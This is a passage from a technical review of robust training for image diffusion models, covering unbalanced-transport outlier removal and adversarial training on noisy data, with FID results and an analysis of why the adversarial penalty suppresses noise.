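min over plans π: τ·(total movement cost of π) + D(π_1‖μ) + D(π_2‖ν).

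Here μ and ν are the two distributions, π_1 and π_2 are the amounts of mass the plan takes from μ and delivers to ν, and D is a divergence. If D is KL and a piece of mass can move to only one place, at a transport cost of d², the plan keeps a fraction e^{−τd²/2} of it. The plan therefore lowers an example's weight exponentially with its transport cost, whereas the KL adversary in DRO raises the weight exponentially with the example's loss.

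The model builds on DDGAN, which generates an image in a few large denoising steps and uses a GAN for each. It replaces the GAN with a generator trained by unbalanced transport, which maps a noisy image directly to a clean one. An earlier version mapped each image to the next, slightly less noisy one, but noise brings outliers and ordinary images closer together, which makes the outliers harder to exclude. In practice, the model also uses a different penalty instead of KL, because training with KL was unstable.

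They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits mixed in:

| Share of digits in training | DDGAN's FID | Their FID | Digits among DDGAN's samples | Digits among theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.76 | 3.43 | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 8.81 | 4.37 | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 14.77 | 6.98 | 9.8% | 3.8% |

DDGAN generated the digits about as often as they appeared in its training data, as a model that fits its data should. The new method generated fewer than half as many. Its FID was also better on clean CIFAR-10, at 2.95 against 3.75, so removing outliers does not explain the whole gain. On celebrity faces, with upside-down faces as the outliers, the FID fell only from 6.48 to 5.99. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that a large τ may also remove rare kinds of clean images. Their method can therefore drop the minority groups that DRO is often meant to protect.

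### Adversarial training on noisy images

Briglia and colleagues use adversarial training to make diffusion models ignore noise in their training data. They leave the clean image x_0 alone and perturb the noisy image x_t. The training loss is

‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖² + λ_t·‖ε_θ(x_t + σ_tδ, t) − (ε_θ(x_t, t) + δ)‖².

The first term is ordinary noise prediction. The second is the penalty described earlier that makes the prediction shift with the noise. The value of δ is a random starting point plus one fast-gradient-sign step that increases the change in the network's prediction.

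δ maximises the change in the prediction, while training minimises the difference between that change and δ. Because these objectives differ, this is not a min-max problem, and the W∞ theorem does not apply to the method as a whole.

In the main experiments, 90% of the training images have added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 per pixel value, compared with 0.5 for the CIFAR-10 data itself. The method uses no information about which images are noisy or how strong the noise is. The table lists the FID for ordinary training first and adversarial training second, always measured against clean images.

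| Data | No added noise | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.2 → 28.68 | 58.05 → 24.70 | 102.68 → 24.81 |
| CelebA (faces) | 3.49 → 19.83 | 54.90 → 14.54 | 96.03 → 16.53 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 9.90 → 57.13 | 53.81 → 44.07 | 95.85 → 44.27 |

Adversarial training made the images much worse when the data were clean and better when they were noisy. On all three data sets, the adversarially trained model even had a better FID after training on noisy images than on clean ones. Adversarial training seems to remove a certain amount of variation from whatever the model learns, which is real detail when the data are clean and mostly noise when they are noisy.

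On 64 × 64 ImageNet, FID improved less, from 97.6 to 83.8 with noise of 0.1 and from 129.4 to 80.3 with noise of 0.2. Training took about 2.5 times as long as usual. On CelebA with noise of 0.1, applying the method only during the last 100 epochs gave an FID of 23.3, so developers can get much of the benefit with less extra training time.

### Why this can help with corrupted data

DRO over clean images should worsen results when the training data are noisy. Noisy data are already more spread out than clean data, and the robust denoiser learns the score of an even wider distribution.

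The penalty of Briglia and colleagues has the opposite effect. Suppose that the training data are Gaussian with variance s² in some direction, and let m be λ_t times the average of δ² in that direction. If δ is independent of the data and the noise, the best linear noise predictor has slope

k = σ_t / (a_t²s²/(1 + m) + σ_t²).

This is the ordinary predictor for data with variance s²/(1 + m), so the penalty makes the model learn narrower data.

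Shrinking every direction equally would remove the same proportion of the picture as of the noise. The choice of δ may explain why the method does better than that. At σ_t = 0.1, the ordinary predictor has a slope of 0.1 in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 1. In a direction that contains only training noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is 5.0. An adversarial search for the largest change in the prediction will therefore favour the noise direction. That makes m larger for the noise than for the main features of the picture, so the penalty removes more of the noise.

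A comparison with random perturbations supports this account. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.1, random perturbations worsened the FID from 58.05 under ordinary training to 79.21, while adversarial ones improved it to 24.70. With noise of 0.2, random perturbations did help, lowering the FID from 102.68 to 68.04. The adversarial perturbations were probably also larger on average, because they add a gradient step to a random start, and this may explain part of the difference.

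The adversary thus helps with corrupted data by finding directions in which the model should discard variation, rather than by preparing the model for a worse data distribution. The method's success on noisy images is therefore weak evidence for DRO over the data, even though both use adversarial perturbations.

The same mechanism does not obviously apply to outliers, which can be far from the clean data and have structure of their own. Briglia and colleagues tested outliers mainly on three-dimensional synthetic data, such as points on a plane surrounded by uniformly scattered points. The ordinary model's sampling paths strayed towards the scattered points, and adversarial training kept them closer to the plane. This is an easier test than removing digits from a set of photographs. They also leave the case where every image is noisy to future work. *Noise Tolerance of Distributionally Robust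 Learning* (Dakhmouche, Lunati and Gorji, 2026) likewise describes systematic robustness to global noise, such as measurement error, as an open problem.

### Attacks during sampling

Briglia and colleagues also attacked the sampler, altering its state at some of the 1,000 sampling steps to change the next denoising step as much as possible. With single-step attacks at 250 sampling steps, the FID was 49.8 for the ordinary model and 19.29 for the adversarially trained one. With attacks at 500 sampling steps, the FIDs were 131.7 and 52.0. Stronger attacks with 20 PGD steps gave similar results, so the robustness is not limited to the single-step attack used in training.

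The FID of 19.29 is better than the adversarially trained model's FID without any attack, which was 28.68 after training on clean images and 24.70 or 24.81 after training on noisy ones. A mild attack apparently restored some of the variation that training had removed. The attack requires access to the sampler's internal states, and Briglia and colleagues present it as a way to study the model's sensitivity rather than as a practical threat.
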